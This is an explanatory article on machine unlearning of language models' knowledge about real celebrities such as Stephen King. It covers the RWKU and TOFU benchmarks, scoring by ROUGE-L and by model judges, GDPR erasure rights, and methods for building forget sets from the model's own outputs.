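# Unlearning what language models know about real, well-known people

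## What does it mean for a language model to forget a famous person?

Machine unlearning is the attempt to make a trained model behave as if it had never learned certain material, without retraining it from scratch. Early research dealt mostly with classifiers, programs that sort inputs into categories. Since 2023 many researchers have turned to large language models, the systems behind chatbots, and some try to remove a trained model's knowledge of one well-known person, called the target. If this worked completely, the model would answer questions about the novelist Stephen King roughly as it answers questions about someone who never appeared in its training text, and its other knowledge would stay the same.

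### Where the facts come from

Most of a language model's knowledge of public figures comes from pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, in which the model learns to predict text from a very large corpus. The text is split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The training procedure then adjusts the model's parameters (the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour) to make the token that actually follows slightly more likely.

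A language model learns that King wrote *The Shining* because its training text, gathered from the web, repeats the fact many times, in encyclopedia articles, book reviews, interviews, fan forums and film listings. Each occurrence moves the parameters a little in the same direction, and the resulting association can be very strong. Eldan and Russinovich (2023), in *Who's Harry Potter?*, found that after the words "Harry Potter's two best friends are", Llama 2 7B, an open model from Meta with about 7 billion parameters, put almost all of its probability on "Ron" or "Hermione".

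After pretraining, developers often fine-tune a model, which means training it for a shorter time on a smaller, chosen set of examples. They do this to make the model follow instructions or answer questions in a certain style. Many unlearning methods are a form of fine-tuning that aims to remove knowledge.

*Does Forgetting Transfer Across Modalities?* (2026) explains that a language model's factual knowledge is spread across its parameters, which makes it hard to erase one piece without harming unrelated abilities. The model has no single record of a person to delete, as a database would. Jin, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *RWKU*, point out that a single remembered fact may also come from many places in the training data, and they compare finding them all to searching for a needle in a haystack. Even if someone found all those documents, deleting them from the corpus would not change a model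 that had already trained on them.

### A definition, and a rival one

In the usual definition, as Jin and colleagues write it, a model $g_\theta$ with parameters $\theta$ has been trained on a corpus $C$, and part of that corpus, $C_f$, contains the material to forget. An unlearning method changes the parameters to $\theta'$, and the updated model should behave like one trained only on $C \setminus C_f$, the rest of the corpus. Eldan and Russinovich set the same goal but require only that the behavior match approximately.

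The retraining standard allows a model to answer when a user asks who King is, because a model trained without any text about him would still produce some answer, which might well be invented. After Eldan and Russinovich applied their method, the model answered "Who is Harry Potter?" by saying he is a British actor, writer and director. That result is reasonable by this standard, since a model trained without any text about the books could plausibly make the same guess.

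Yao, Xu and Liu (2023), in *Large Language Model Unlearning*, object to this reply because they think no answer is better than a false one. They also drop the comparison with a retrained model. They define unlearning as successful when the model's outputs on the unwanted prompts differ as much as possible from the original outputs, and they accept even blank or unreadable text there. The effect should also extend to similar prompts not used in the unlearning, ordinary prompts should get nearly the same answers as before, and the procedure should take far less computation than retraining.

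Yao and colleagues' test is more practical, because anyone can run it on the model at hand, but it is also weaker. Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *TOFU*, ask how anybody could know whether a model that always declines to discuss a person has lost the information or still contains it. Comparison with a model that never had the information would answer that, so the retraining standard has remained the ideal even where nobody can apply it.

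The forget set is the texts or question-answer pairs about the target that the unlearning method runs on. The retain set is material that the model must keep, and many methods train on it at the same time to limit the damage. When the target is a person, the forget set is always a sample of what the model knows about them, because nobody can list all of that knowledge in advance. *Unveiling Entity-Level Unlearning for Large Language Models* (Ma, Feng and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes the forget set from this full knowledge. A method may therefore succeed on all twenty questions in its forget set but leave other facts about the person untouched.

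### Why nobody has the ideal model

Retraining a model from scratch for each person who asks to be forgotten would take too much computation to be practical. Eldan and Russinovich report that pretraining Llama 2 7B, a small model even in 2023, took more than 184,000 GPU-hours. Outside researchers could not retrain most open models anyway, because the developers have not released the pretraining data.

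Even a rich laboratory that had its own corpus and agreed to pay would have to decide what to leave out. King turns up in bestseller lists, film histories, lawsuits, newspaper columns and other novelists' interviews. If the laboratory removed only the pages mainly about him, many facts about him would remain in the rest. Removing every page that names him would also remove a lot of knowledge about other people and things. Maini and colleagues ask of former presidents and global pop stars, "what does it even mean to forget them?" They leave the question open, and it may have no exact answer for people that famous.

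For a set of books, researchers can sometimes find a model that wasn't trained on them. *Harry Potter is Still Here!* (2025) uses ICLM-7B, whose pretraining did not include the Harry Potter series, as its reference for how a model without that knowledge behaves. The comparison is rough because models with different training also differ in many other ways. Even a rough reference is hard to imagine for Stephen King, because any broad sample of the English-language web used for pretraining will include text about him.

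### Forgetting Stephen King

Researchers have no reference model to compare against, so they sort facts into those the model should forget and those it should keep. Jin and colleagues use Stephen King as an example. A model instructed to forget him should no longer be able to name the author of *The Shining*, but it should still be able to name Jack Nicholson as the actor who plays Jack Torrance in the film adaptation.

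The second fact is neighbour knowledge, which is closely related to the target but not entirely contained in what the model knows about him. Both questions mention *The Shining*, and a single paragraph of an encyclopedia article may well answer both. A method that weakens everything the model associates with *The Shining* would remove the first fact as intended, but would also damage the second, which the model should keep. A method that changes too little would leave both facts intact.

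The example also departs from the formal definition. Many pages about the film mention King, and a model trained without any of those pages might know less about Jack Torrance than the original did. Under the retraining standard, that loss would be correct. In the example, it is an error, because facts about Torrance are sorted as ones to keep. In practice, then, research on real people asks for the removal of facts about a person rather than the influence of documents. Someone has to decide which facts belong to the person and which to the neighbours, and some belong to both. For example, the film departs from the novel in ways King disliked, which is a fact about both King and the film.

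### Why celebrities, when few of them will ask

Famous people make convenient targets because most models already know them. Jin and colleagues checked this by measuring how well several models continued passages from Wikipedia. The models reproduced descriptions of very famous people more accurately than text from little-read pages or pages written after the models' training. An experimenter can therefore run the same test on many models without first teaching them anything, and can check whether the answers are right because the facts are public.

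A person also has a name, which identifies whom the removal concerns, even if the last section's awkward cases remain. Jin and colleagues contrast a person with a general ability, such as knowledge useful for building weapons, whose boundaries are much harder to define. Removal by name also resembles a real request, as *From Anchors to Supervision* (2026) argues for the removal of whole entities. A person who wants to disappear from a model will supply a name, not a list of web pages.

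Such requests have a legal basis in Europe. Article 17 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), or *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), gives people a right to have an organisation erase their personal data "without undue delay" if at least one of six grounds applies. For example, the data may no longer be necessary, the person may have withdrawn consent, or the organisation may have processed the data unlawfully. The right does not apply where the processing is necessary for freedom of expression and information, among other exceptions.

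The article does not mention public figures. Their position is weaker because courts and regulators balance privacy against the public's interest. In the Google Spain case of 2014, which the European Audiovisual Observatory summarises, the EU's Court of Justice held that a person's role in public life can justify keeping a search result that the person wants removed. Regulators still reason this way. The European Data Protection Board's factsheet *Search engine delisting* (2026) gives the example of a high-ranking official who wants a link to an article about a corruption scandal removed, and concludes that the search engine may refuse.

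Both of those sources concern links, which a search engine can drop while the page itself stays online. A model has no separate entry for a person that could be removed in the same way. The EDPB's 2024 opinion nonetheless concluded that models trained on personal data are not always anonymous, so the GDPR can apply to them. In July 2026 the Board released draft guidelines on web scraping for consultation. National Law Review's *Regulating the Irreversible* (2026) notes that the Board acknowledges in them that developers cannot currently make a model unlearn easily.

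A president or a pop star would thus often have a weak claim to erasure, and probably little practical use for it. Maini and colleagues expect people to exercise the right to erasure mainly over documents that are rare in the training data, and their typical claimant is a private individual mentioned in a single Wikipedia article. Most of this research uses celebrities in place of such individuals because experimenters can count on the model containing facts about them.

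### From Harry Potter to real people

This line of work began with a fictional character, when Eldan and Russinovich, both at Microsoft, tried in October 2023 to remove the Harry Potter books from Llama 2 7B. They rejected the simplest method, penalising the model whenever it predicts the books' text correctly. Most words in a novel have little to do with that novel. If Harry introduces himself with "my name is", a penalty on the next word mainly damages the model's ability to predict how people introduce themselves. A penalty on "Ron" as the name of Harry's best friend would eventually just make the model predict "Hermione" instead.

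They needed a replacement for each token instead: whatever a model that had never read the books would have predicted at that point. They estimated it in two ways and combined them. One was to train a copy of the model further on the books, so that it leaned towards Potter even without being prompted. Tokens whose scores rose in this reinforced copy were probably specific to the books, and the researchers marked them down in proportion:

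$$v_{\text{generic}} = v_{\text{baseline}} - \alpha\,\text{ReLU}(v_{\text{reinforced}} - v_{\text{baseline}})$$

Here each $v$ is a list of scores, one for every possible next token, and $\alpha$ is a positive number that sets the strength of the correction. ReLU turns negative differences into zero, so only the scores that rose affect the correction. For the other estimate, they had OpenAI's GPT-4 pick out about 1,500 distinctive expressions and suggest generic substitutes, such as "Mystic Academy" for "Hogwarts" and "Skyball" for "Quidditch". They ran the original model on the substituted text and recorded its predictions. They then fine-tuned the model on the real text of the books, with the generic predictions as the right answers.

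The fine-tuning took about one hour of processor time. After the prompt "Harry Potter studies", the probability of "magic" fell from 22% to zero within 120 training steps. The largest loss on seven standard tests of general ability was 2.3 percentage points. *The Boy Who Survived* (2024) found the removal harder than Eldan and Russinovich had reported, and *Harry Potter is Still Here!* later tested this and other methods for leaks. Eldan and Russinovich had warned that their technique would probably work less well on non-fiction. This limitation matters for real people, whose biographies consist largely of ordinary cities, schools and employers, with few words as easy to swap as "Quidditch".

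In January 2024, Maini and colleagues instead introduced TOFU (Task of Fictitious Unlearning), a benchmark of 200 invented authors with 20 question-answer pairs each. GPT-4 wrote the biographies. In a first trial, it gave most of the authors birth years in the 1970s and book titles full of "echoes" and "whispers", so the researchers fixed details such as birthplace, birth year, genre and parents' occupations beforehand. An experimenter fine-tunes a model on all 200 authors and then tries to remove 2, 10 or 20 of them. The questions about those authors form the forget set, and the questions about the others form the retain set. Because the invented facts appear only in the fine-tuning data, the experimenter can also train a comparison model that never saw the forget set, which isn't possible with celebrities.

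The drawback of that control is that the model learned its facts from one tidy list in a brief fine-tuning run, rather than from thousands of scattered pages. In June 2024 Jin and colleagues introduced RWKU (Real-World Knowledge Unlearning), a benchmark whose targets are 200 of the most famous real people. Both benchmarks are still in use. Han, Gutiérrez-Basulto and colleagues (2026) tested their method on both in *Consistency-Aware Editing for Entity-level Unlearning in Language Models*.

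## How is forgetting of a real person tested?

To test whether a model has forgotten someone, researchers question it about that person before and after unlearning and compare the answers. The questions, called probes, must concern facts the original model knew. Researchers also need probes for neighbour knowledge, which the model should retain. Jin and colleagues assembled both kinds for RWKU in April 2024, and researchers were still testing new methods on them in 2026.

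### Choosing 200 people

Jin and colleagues started from the polling company YouGov's public ranking of the most famous people of all time. They matched the names to Wikipedia pages, sorted them by page views and kept the top 200.

To check that models already knew these 200 people, the researchers ran four kinds of text through Phi-2, Llama 2 and Llama 3 and took two measurements. The texts were Wikipedia descriptions of the people, descriptions from little-read pages, descriptions from pages too new for the models to have trained on, and passages from C4, a large collection of web text.

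Exact memorization measures how often the model continues a passage word for word. The model sees the beginning of the text and picks the likeliest next token several times in a row, and the experimenter checks whether the result matches the original. Negative log-likelihood measures how much the real text surprises the model. For a text $x$ of $T$ tokens it is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{NLL}}(x) = -\frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{i=1}^{T-1}\log p(x_i \mid x_{<i})$$

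where $p(x_i \mid x_{<i})$ is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. If the model gives every token a probability of one half, the result is about 0.69. If it gives each only one tenth, the result is about 2.3.

All three models did better on the famous people by both measures. This is good evidence that the models had learned the wording of those pages, but it doesn't show which individual facts they could state when asked. Jin and colleagues tested that separately, question by question.

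### Writing and filtering the questions

Jin and colleagues gave GPT-4 passages from each person's Wikipedia page and had it write more question-answer pairs than they needed. Each question had to have a single correct answer that was a short phrase. Some questions are sentences with a gap, such as "Stephen King was born in ___, Maine". Others are direct questions, such as which pseudonym King has published under (Richard Bachman). GPT-4 also wrote nine types of adversarial probe, which use devices such as role play or a foreign language to draw out an answer that the model might otherwise not give.

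Jin and colleagues then tested Llama 3 8B, an open model from Meta with 8 billion parameters, on the questions and discarded every question it did not answer correctly. They checked the format and type of the remaining questions by hand.

The neighbour probes cover related subjects linked from each person's Wikipedia page, chosen by popularity and with GPT-4's help. Stephen King's neighbours include the film *The Shawshank Redemption*, and one probe is about who directed it (Frank Darabont).

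The finished benchmark has 13,131 probes about the 200 people: 3,268 with a gap to fill, 2,879 direct questions and 6,984 adversarial ones. Another 11,379 probes test neighbour knowledge. This averages about 16 gap sentences, 14 direct questions, 35 adversarial probes and 57 neighbour probes per person. RWKU also includes text passages for membership inference, which estimates from a model's probabilities whether a text was in its training data.

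The few examples that Jin and colleagues print include mistakes that the manual checks missed. One probe in the forget set asks who wrote *Lord of the Flies*, "an early influence on Stephen King". The expected answer is William Golding, so a model that correctly keeps this fact is penalised for remembering King. A neighbour probe asks the model to complete the title of the novella behind *The Shawshank Redemption*, but King wrote that novella. Two of the six direct questions printed for King ask for his pseudonym, so there are fewer separate facts than probes. These examples are too few to show how common such errors are across 24,510 probes, but small differences between methods deserve some caution.

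### A name and no documents

RWKU has a stricter rule about training material than most earlier benchmarks. The experimenter receives the original model, the person's name and usually a short description to distinguish them from namesakes. RWKU supplies no text about the person for the unlearning method to train on and no text containing knowledge the model should keep, and its probes are only for testing.

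Jin and colleagues argue that a test is closer to a real request when it gives the unlearning method no text to work from. The original training documents are usually unavailable, and feeding private or copyrighted text to the model could leak it a second time. They also distrust small samples of text that the model should still know, because a sample that differs from the full training data can distort the model's performance. Under this rule, any method that needs text must find or generate its own.

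Later researchers have kept RWKU's probes but relaxed the rule. In *Unlearning That Lasts* (2025), Singh, Müller and colleagues removed knowledge of ten people at once and let several methods train on text about ten other celebrities as a retain set. Their scores aren't directly comparable with those in the original RWKU experiments, where methods usually removed knowledge of one person at a time.

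### Scoring an answer by its words

Jin and colleagues score the answers with ROUGE-L recall, a measure from research on automatic summaries. It finds the longest sequence of words that the reference answer and the model's answer share in the same order, though not necessarily side by side, and divides its length by the length of the reference:

$$\text{ROUGE-L recall} = \frac{\text{words shared in order}}{\text{words in the reference}}$$

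The model counts as having forgotten the target if it scores low on the target's probes, and as having kept its other knowledge if it scores high on the neighbour probes. Maini and colleagues had already used this measure in TOFU as a substitute for accuracy, because it allows for small differences in phrasing. It also takes little compute, so any laboratory can use it.

One of RWKU's questions asks which school King attended before Lisbon High School, and the reference answer is "Durham Elementary School". Five possible answers would score as follows:

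| Model's answer | Words shared in order | Score | What the answer reveals |
|---|---|---|---|
| He went to Durham Elementary School | 3 of 3 | 1.00 | The model knows the fact |
| A primary school in Durham | 1 of 3 | 0.33 | The model knows most or all of it |
| Bangor Elementary School | 2 of 3 | 0.67 | The model is wrong |
| I do not know | 0 of 3 | 0.00 | The model may have forgotten or may be declining to answer |
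| and and and and | 0 of 3 | 0.00 | The unlearning has damaged the model |

The wrong school scores twice as high as the correct paraphrase. The refusal and the gibberish both score as perfect forgetting, though a user would find them very different. Because recall ignores extra words, even "It was not Durham Elementary School" would score 1.00.

When reference answers are long, a correct answer can also score lower than a wrong one because its words are in a different order. In an example from Singh and colleagues, the reference is "The capital of France is Paris". The answer "Paris is the capital of France" scores only 0.5, while "The capital of France is Marseille" scores 0.83. This is less of a problem in RWKU because its references are short phrases, and a model gets full marks if the exact phrase appears anywhere in its answer.

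### Asking another model to judge

Singh and colleagues replaced ROUGE-L with a judge, a second language model (Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash) that checks whether an answer is correct, given the question and a reference answer. On 360 answers about historical events, the judge's verdicts agreed closely with those of six human evaluators, while ROUGE-L agreed poorly. However, the evaluators saw the judge's verdicts before giving their own, which may have increased agreement.

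They also wrote nine paraphrases of every RWKU question and asked each one both on its own and after three unrelated questions with their answers. A fact counts as forgotten only if the model fails every time. They justify this strict rule by citing the GDPR, which they read as requiring that nobody can recover the information.

The methods looked much less effective with both changes in place, mostly because of the repeated questioning. Negative preference optimization (NPO) lowers the probability of the unwanted text while limiting damage to the model. After NPO, Microsoft's small model Phi-3 Mini had a ROUGE-L score of 22.3 out of 100 on RWKU's direct questions. Using the judge instead of ROUGE-L barely changed the result, with 24.4% correct on the original questions. The figure rose to 50.4% when the model had to fail every version of a question to count as having forgotten the answer.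 The judge made a bigger difference on the gap sentences than on the direct questions, raising the score from 22.5 to 33.7. Adding the repeated questions raised it to 55.4.

Extra attempts also raise the score of a model that has forgotten nothing. The untouched Phi-3 Mini went from 61.1% to 78.6% on the direct questions under the same change. Some of the increase after unlearning may therefore be luck, especially where the answer is easy to guess, such as the number of novellas in a collection. The strict rule can show whether a model can still produce a fact, but it overstates how often an ordinary user would see it.

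Yüce, Nikolaou and Flammarion adopted this approach in *Learning What to Forget* (June 2026), which introduces an unlearning method that learns which words in a text carry the information to remove. They report RWKU's original scores, which they call a "legacy reporting panel", mainly for comparison with older work. They object that ROUGE-L penalizes correct answers worded differently from the reference and rewards generic or repetitive answers that happen to share words with it. Using ROUGE-L can therefore change which method appears best.

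Their own results partly support this. Among the eight methods they tested on RWKU, ROUGE-L and the judge ranked the same three lowest, in the same order, but disagreed on the order of the five strongest. Their own method ranked first for forgetting by ROUGE-L but third by the judge, while a method from Singh and colleagues moved from fourth to first. ROUGE-L thus seems good enough to identify weak methods, but not to choose between the leading ones.

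Yüce and colleagues also adjust for what the original model knew. Let $J$ be the share of target questions that the model answers correctly in at least one version, and $K$ its average score on the facts it should keep. They calculate

$$\text{forget quality} = 1 - \frac{J_{\text{after}}}{J_{\text{before}}}, \qquad \text{retain degradation} = 1 - \frac{K_{\text{after}}}{K_{\text{before}}}$$

and subtract the second from the first, treating any negative result as zero. For example, direct preference optimization trains the model to prefer a substitute text to the original one. It lowered $J$ from 84.8 to 74.4, a forget quality of 12.3%, but it also lowered $K$ from 65.8 to 54.6, a degradation of 17.0%. Its final score was therefore zero, although its ROUGE-L score on the target had fallen by about 27%. The subtraction treats a given percentage of lost neighbour knowledge as exactly as bad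 as the same percentage of forgetting is good. That is a choice about priorities, and someone handling a legal request might weigh the two differently.

ROUGE-L, the older measure, still affects these results. A full evaluation with the judge, GPT-5.4 mini, cost Yüce and colleagues about $180, so they chose each method's settings mainly by ROUGE-L and used the judge only on the finished models. The judge agreed with human labels on about 96% of 440 answers, but those answers were about TOFU's invented authors, so its agreement on real people is less certain.

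A judge corrects the paraphrase and the wrong school in the table above, but it can't tell the last two rows apart. Neither "I do not know" nor a string of repeated words gives the fact, so it would count both as forgetting. Singh and colleagues saw this problem with gradient ascent, which trains a model to predict the forget set badly. Afterwards, Phi-3 Mini could answer only 2.3% of the direct questions about the targets, which is close to an ideal result. But it could also answer only 2.0% of those about their neighbours, and its replies to ordinary instructions almost never matched the original model's in quality. A forgetting score therefore means little without a measure of what else the model can still do.

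### Other collections of real people

RWKU has many people but only about 30 ordinary questions for each. In *Opt-Out*, Choi, Rim and colleagues (2024) built ELUDe (Entity-Level Unlearning Dataset) for removing everything a model knows about a person. They took only 20 people from Wikipedia's most popular pages and had GPT-4o turn every paragraph of each page into as many question-answer pairs as it could. This gave 15,651 pairs about the targets, or nearly 800 per person.

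ELUDe also has 90,954 pairs about 144 neighbours. A neighbour must be a person whose page and the target's page link to each other, so films don't qualify. The pairs could help show whether a model confuses one person with a colleague or rival, but they wouldn't detect that a model had forgotten Jack Nicholson's role in *The Shining* unless Nicholson were a neighbour.

Unlike RWKU, ELUDe supplies training material. Choi and colleagues ran their unlearning methods on the full set of pairs about a target and measured forgetting on that same set. A good score therefore shows that a method worked on the facts it was given, but not whether the model also forgot other facts about the target. They also had to drop TOFU's main statistical test, which compares the unlearned model with one that never saw the forget set, because no such model exists for real celebrities. Instead, they combined ROUGE-L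 with two probability-based measures. One of these can detect when a model still assigns the correct answer a higher probability than wrong ones, even if it no longer gives that answer.

RETURN (Real-world Personal Data Unlearning), from *Learning to Refuse* (2024), covers far more people, 2,492 in all, with 20 question-answer pairs for each. It is meant to test the removal of personal data in realistic conditions. The names come from PopQA, a collection of about 14,000 questions, rather than from a ranking of fame. They include people whose birthplace, occupation or parents appear in PopQA, along with directors, composers, authors and others credited with a work. The background facts come from the opening summaries of their Wikipedia pages. Because it covers each person only briefly, RETURN suits comparisons across many people better than a thorough check of any one of them.

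### Two objections to fixed questions

Singh and colleagues doubt that a small set of probes can test whether a model has forgotten everything about a person. A model may have learned thousands of things about King, including plots, quotations, opinions and rumours, while RWKU covers perhaps two dozen distinct facts, all from Wikipedia. With about 14 direct questions per person, one changed answer moves that person's score by 7 percentage points. Singh and colleagues therefore built a narrower test of 100 specific questions about five historical events, which they use alongside RWKU.

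RWKU's original rule bars methods from training on the probes, so the probes can serve roughly as a sample of what a model knows about a person and don't need to cover everything. The main RWKU experiments also average over 100 people, which gives a much steadier score than testing one. But a sample should be representative, and these questions favour the facts that an encyclopedia emphasises. One correct answer proves that some knowledge remains, but a model that gets every question wrong may still know something about the person. RWKU is therefore more convincing as a way to compare methods than as proof that any of them has removed all knowledge of a person.

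The other objection is that the questions were filtered to those Llama 3 8B could answer in 2024. Before any unlearning, the instruction-following version of that model scored 79.6 on the forget probes, while Phi-3 Mini scored only 51.8. Questions that Phi-3 Mini could never answer cannot be used to measure what it has forgotten. Dividing by the original score, as Yüce and colleagues do, mostly corrects for this.

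No such correction exists for larger and newer models, which are likely to know many facts about King that Llama 3 8B did not. The filter removed questions about those facts, so a newer model could fail every RWKU probe and still know a great deal about him. It is unclear how much this matters in practice, partly because experiments still use older models. Yüce and colleagues used Phi-3 Mini for their RWKU tests in 2026. A simple remedy is to generate new questions and filter them with the same model that will be tested for forgetting, though this makes the results somewhat less comparable with earlier ones.

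## What should the model be trained to forget when its training data is unavailable?

Most unlearning methods need a forget set, but a request to make a model forget Stephen King may contain only his name. King could list facts about his life, but he can't see which of them the model learned, and he would surely leave out many that it did. Relying on lists from users is also a security risk, according to *From Anchors to Supervision*, because someone could submit facts about another person, or text with a hidden trigger that damages the model later.

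There is also a theoretical obstacle. In *Why Forget-Only Unlearning Needs Memorization*, Radić, Singhal and Sanyal (2026) show that a developer who has the trained model and the exact examples to remove, but no other training data, cannot always match a model retrained without those examples. This is because two datasets can produce the same trained model but require different models once the same examples are removed. For example, a program might learn a cut-off by storing only the highest value in its data. If that value has to be removed, the correct new cut-off is the second-highest value, which the program never stored. Forgetting a celebrity is somewhat harder than the case in the paper, because the developer usually lacks the exact examples too. However, large language models store far more of their data than the program in this example, so the result doesn't establish how well approximate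 unlearning can work.

Researchers can write the forget set from public sources. *Does Forgetting Transfer Across Modalities?* uses a compact set of public facts to test whether a model that forgets an entity in text also forgets it in pictures. Such a set is easy to check, but it may not match what the model learned, so since 2024 several research groups have tried to get the facts from the model itself.

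### Letting the model write about the person

Jin and colleagues proposed the simplest version along with RWKU. They prompted the original model to write descriptions of the target person and used those texts as the forget set. For comparison, they ran gradient ascent on descriptions from each person's Wikipedia page. They ran unlearning on 100 people, one at a time, training either all of the model's parameters or, with LoRA, only a small number of added ones.

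| Model and training | Text to forget | Target score (lower is better) | Neighbour score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, before | – | 79.6 | 90.7 |
| All parameters | Self-written | 41.9 | 79.0 |
| All parameters | Wikipedia | 41.4 | 68.1 |
| LoRA | Self-written | 61.3 | 85.3 |
| LoRA | Wikipedia | 68.2 | 77.5 |
| Phi-3 Mini, before | – | 51.8 | 58.3 |
| All parameters | Self-written | 21.6 | 50.2 |
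| All parameters | Wikipedia | 42.2 | 54.6 |
| LoRA | Self-written | 44.8 | 56.7 |
| LoRA | Wikipedia | 51.6 | 57.4 |

When Jin and colleagues trained all of Llama 3's parameters, Wikipedia and self-written text removed about the same amount of knowledge about the target, but the neighbour score fell by 22.6 points with Wikipedia and by 11.7 with self-written text. On Phi-3, self-written text removed far more knowledge about the target than Wikipedia did, but also slightly more neighbour knowledge.

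Unlearning Wikipedia text did work better on RWKU's membership inference test, which measures the model's loss, or how poorly it predicts a passage. Llama 3's loss on passages about the target was 226.7 before unlearning. It rose to 1,640.9 after unlearning Wikipedia text, but only to 258.6 after unlearning self-written text. Part of the larger rise was general damage, since the loss on unrelated passages also rose from 230.4 to 766.2. Still, a model that unlearns its own descriptions of a person seems to predict other people's descriptions almost as well as before.

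To explain why self-written text does less damage, Jin and colleagues suggest that Wikipedia covers more of a person's life but includes a lot of irrelevant material, while the model's own text is probably closer to its memory. This is plausible, but they didn't test it, and the two kinds of text may also differ in length and style.

*Concept Unlearning in Large Language Models via Self-Constructed Knowledge Triplets* (Yamashita, Yamanaka and colleagues, 2025) provides a partial test. The researchers ran gradient ascent on Wikipedia articles about 30 real people and, separately, on explanatory sentences that the model had written about them. On Mistral 7B, both versions removed every tested fact about the target. The model could still give 33.1% of the tested facts about other people after unlearning with its own sentences, compared with 12.4% after unlearning with Wikipedia. On Llama 3.1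 8B, the figures were 54.8% and 20.6%, although 4.0% of the target's facts survived with the self-written sentences.

Self-written text therefore has an advantage outside RWKU too, but that advantage isn't enough. Mistral lost two thirds of the tested facts about other people, and a loss that large would make the model useless for most purposes.

### How much of a person can a model list?

A model that describes King once will probably mention his best-known novels and leave out nearly everything else. Ma and colleagues measured how such gaps affect unlearning. They used TOFU's invented authors because the 20 question-answer pairs for each author contain everything the model has learned about that author.

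Their method has the model generate pairs of questions and answers about the author. The model first writes the questions, and the researchers keep those that contain the author's name and don't repeat earlier ones. The model then answers each question, always choosing the most likely next token. Finally, the researchers ask the model five times whether its answer is correct, shuffling the "Yes" and "No" options, and keep the pair only if the model chooses "Yes" every time.

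They compared 20 pairs obtained this way with the 20 true ones. Their main measure, forget quality, is the p-value of TOFU's statistical test. A higher value means weaker evidence of a difference between the unlearned model and one never trained on the author. With NPO, forget quality was 0.5253 for the true set and 0.0875 for the constructed one. The correct answers still had an average probability of 0.51 after unlearning on the constructed set, compared with 0.03 after unlearning on the true set. The difference in forget quality was smaller for other methods. With plain gradient ascent, it was 0.1740 for the true set and 0.1012 for the constructed one. With a method that trains the model to prefer refusals, it barely differed between the sets.

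To explain the gap, Ma and colleagues defined a measure called knowledge coverage. They match each constructed pair to the true pair that it most resembles, using an automatic similarity score. If $S_T$ is the set of true pairs, then

$$\text{coverage} = \frac{1}{|S_T|}\sum_{j \in S_T} M(j)$$

where $M(j)$ is the best score among the constructed pairs matched to true pair $j$, or zero if there are none. They then had the model keep questioning itself until the set reached a given size:

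| Pairs in the constructed set | Coverage | Average rounds of questioning |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.21 | 1.00 |
| 20 | 0.31 | 6.45 |
| 30 | 0.37 | 17.35 |
| 40 | 0.41 | 35.75 |

Each constructed pair counts towards only one true pair, so ten pairs could reach a coverage of at most 0.50. Forty pairs could cover everything, but they reached only 0.41. The last ten took more than 18 extra rounds and raised coverage by 0.05.

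Larger sets improved forgetting, but with four of the five methods they also did more damage to the model's general ability, probably because a larger set means more training steps. Ma and colleagues therefore kept the size at 20 and replaced a quarter, half, three quarters or all of the constructed pairs with true ones. As the share of true pairs increased, forget quality rose for most methods and general ability stayed about the same.

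This is reasonable evidence that coverage matters apart from size, but it probably overstates how much, because the true pairs are also the test questions. Each replacement both adds a missing fact and trains the model on another test question. The same applies to NPO's 0.5253. A real forget set could cover the same fact in different words and do worse on the test.

### Facts left out, and facts the model never knew

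A constructed forget set can omit things the model knows or include things it never learned. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) call either mismatch forget-set misalignment in *Confess What You Know*. Their September 2026 experiments separate the effects of the two.

They took 20 of TOFU's invented authors and divided 15 question-answer pairs about each into three groups of five. Llama 2 7B learned two of the groups, and only one of these went into the forget set. It never saw the third group, which stood for facts that a user wrongly believes the model knows. The model also learned all 20 pairs about each of the other 180 authors. Kim and colleagues then ran 60 steps of gradient ascent, once on the learned pairs in the request alone and once with the unlearned ones added. The average probability of the correct answers changed as follows:

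| Facts tested | Before | Request has only learned facts | Request also has never-learned facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned and requested | 0.995 | 0.312 | 0.292 |
| Learned but left out of the request | 0.996 | 0.624 | 0.382 |
| About the other 180 authors | 0.995 | 0.658 | 0.412 |

The omitted facts became less likely, but barely more so than facts about other authors. This drop therefore came mostly from general damage to the model, and forgetting five facts about a person had almost no specific effect on five others about the same person.

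Adding the never-learned facts hardly changed the probability of the requested facts, but it lowered the probability of facts about the other authors from 0.658 to 0.412. The damage looks smaller in the model's answers, where ROUGE-L recall on the other authors fell from 64.0 to 60.9 out of 100. So the model often still produced much of the right wording, even though it gave those facts a lower probability.

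Kim and colleagues explain both results with gradients. The gradient of the loss on a set of facts is the direction in which a small change to the parameters would make the model worse at those facts fastest. One step of gradient ascent on a forget set $F$ moves the parameters from $\theta$ to $\theta + \eta g_F$, where $g_F$ is that gradient and $\eta$ is the step size. For any other set of facts $D$, the loss then changes by about

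$$\Delta L(D) \approx \eta\,\langle g_F, g_D\rangle$$

The inner product $\langle g_F, g_D\rangle$ multiplies the matching entries of the two gradients and adds up the results. If it is large and positive, the step that harms $F$ also harms $D$. If it is near zero, $D$ is nearly unaffected.

The gradient for the requested facts overlapped no more with the gradient for the omitted facts about the same author than with the gradient for the facts about other authors, which matches the table's first result. But the gradient for the never-learned facts overlapped strongly with the gradient for the facts the model should keep. Kim and colleagues think this is because the model has nothing stored to weaken for a never-learned fact, so the update weakens whatever the model generally uses to answer such questions.

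The formula is only an approximation for a single small step, and they recomputed it throughout training. A large inner product could also just mean that unfamiliar facts produce large gradients. However, they found the same pattern when they later compared three constructed forget sets using a measure that ignores the gradients' size. The larger the share of never-learned facts in a set, the more closely the gradient for those facts lined up with the gradient for knowledge the model should keep.

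### Getting the model to confess

Kim and colleagues address this problem with a procedure they call confession. They first give the model the target's name and ask it five times for everything it remembers about that person. GPT-4o then breaks the replies into triplets, each with a subject, a relation and an object, and splits any that contain several facts. For example, a statement about Donald Trump's economics degree from the Wharton School would yield one triplet for the school and another for the field of study.

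If the object has details of its own, a step called reconfession prompts the model for them, such as the year of publication if the model has named a book. GPT-4o then turns each item into a question with a short answer. Finally, the model answers every question five more times, and a smaller language model estimates how much those answers contradict the original. The procedure drops pairs with too much contradiction. It keeps false answers that the model gives consistently, because the model would also give them to users.

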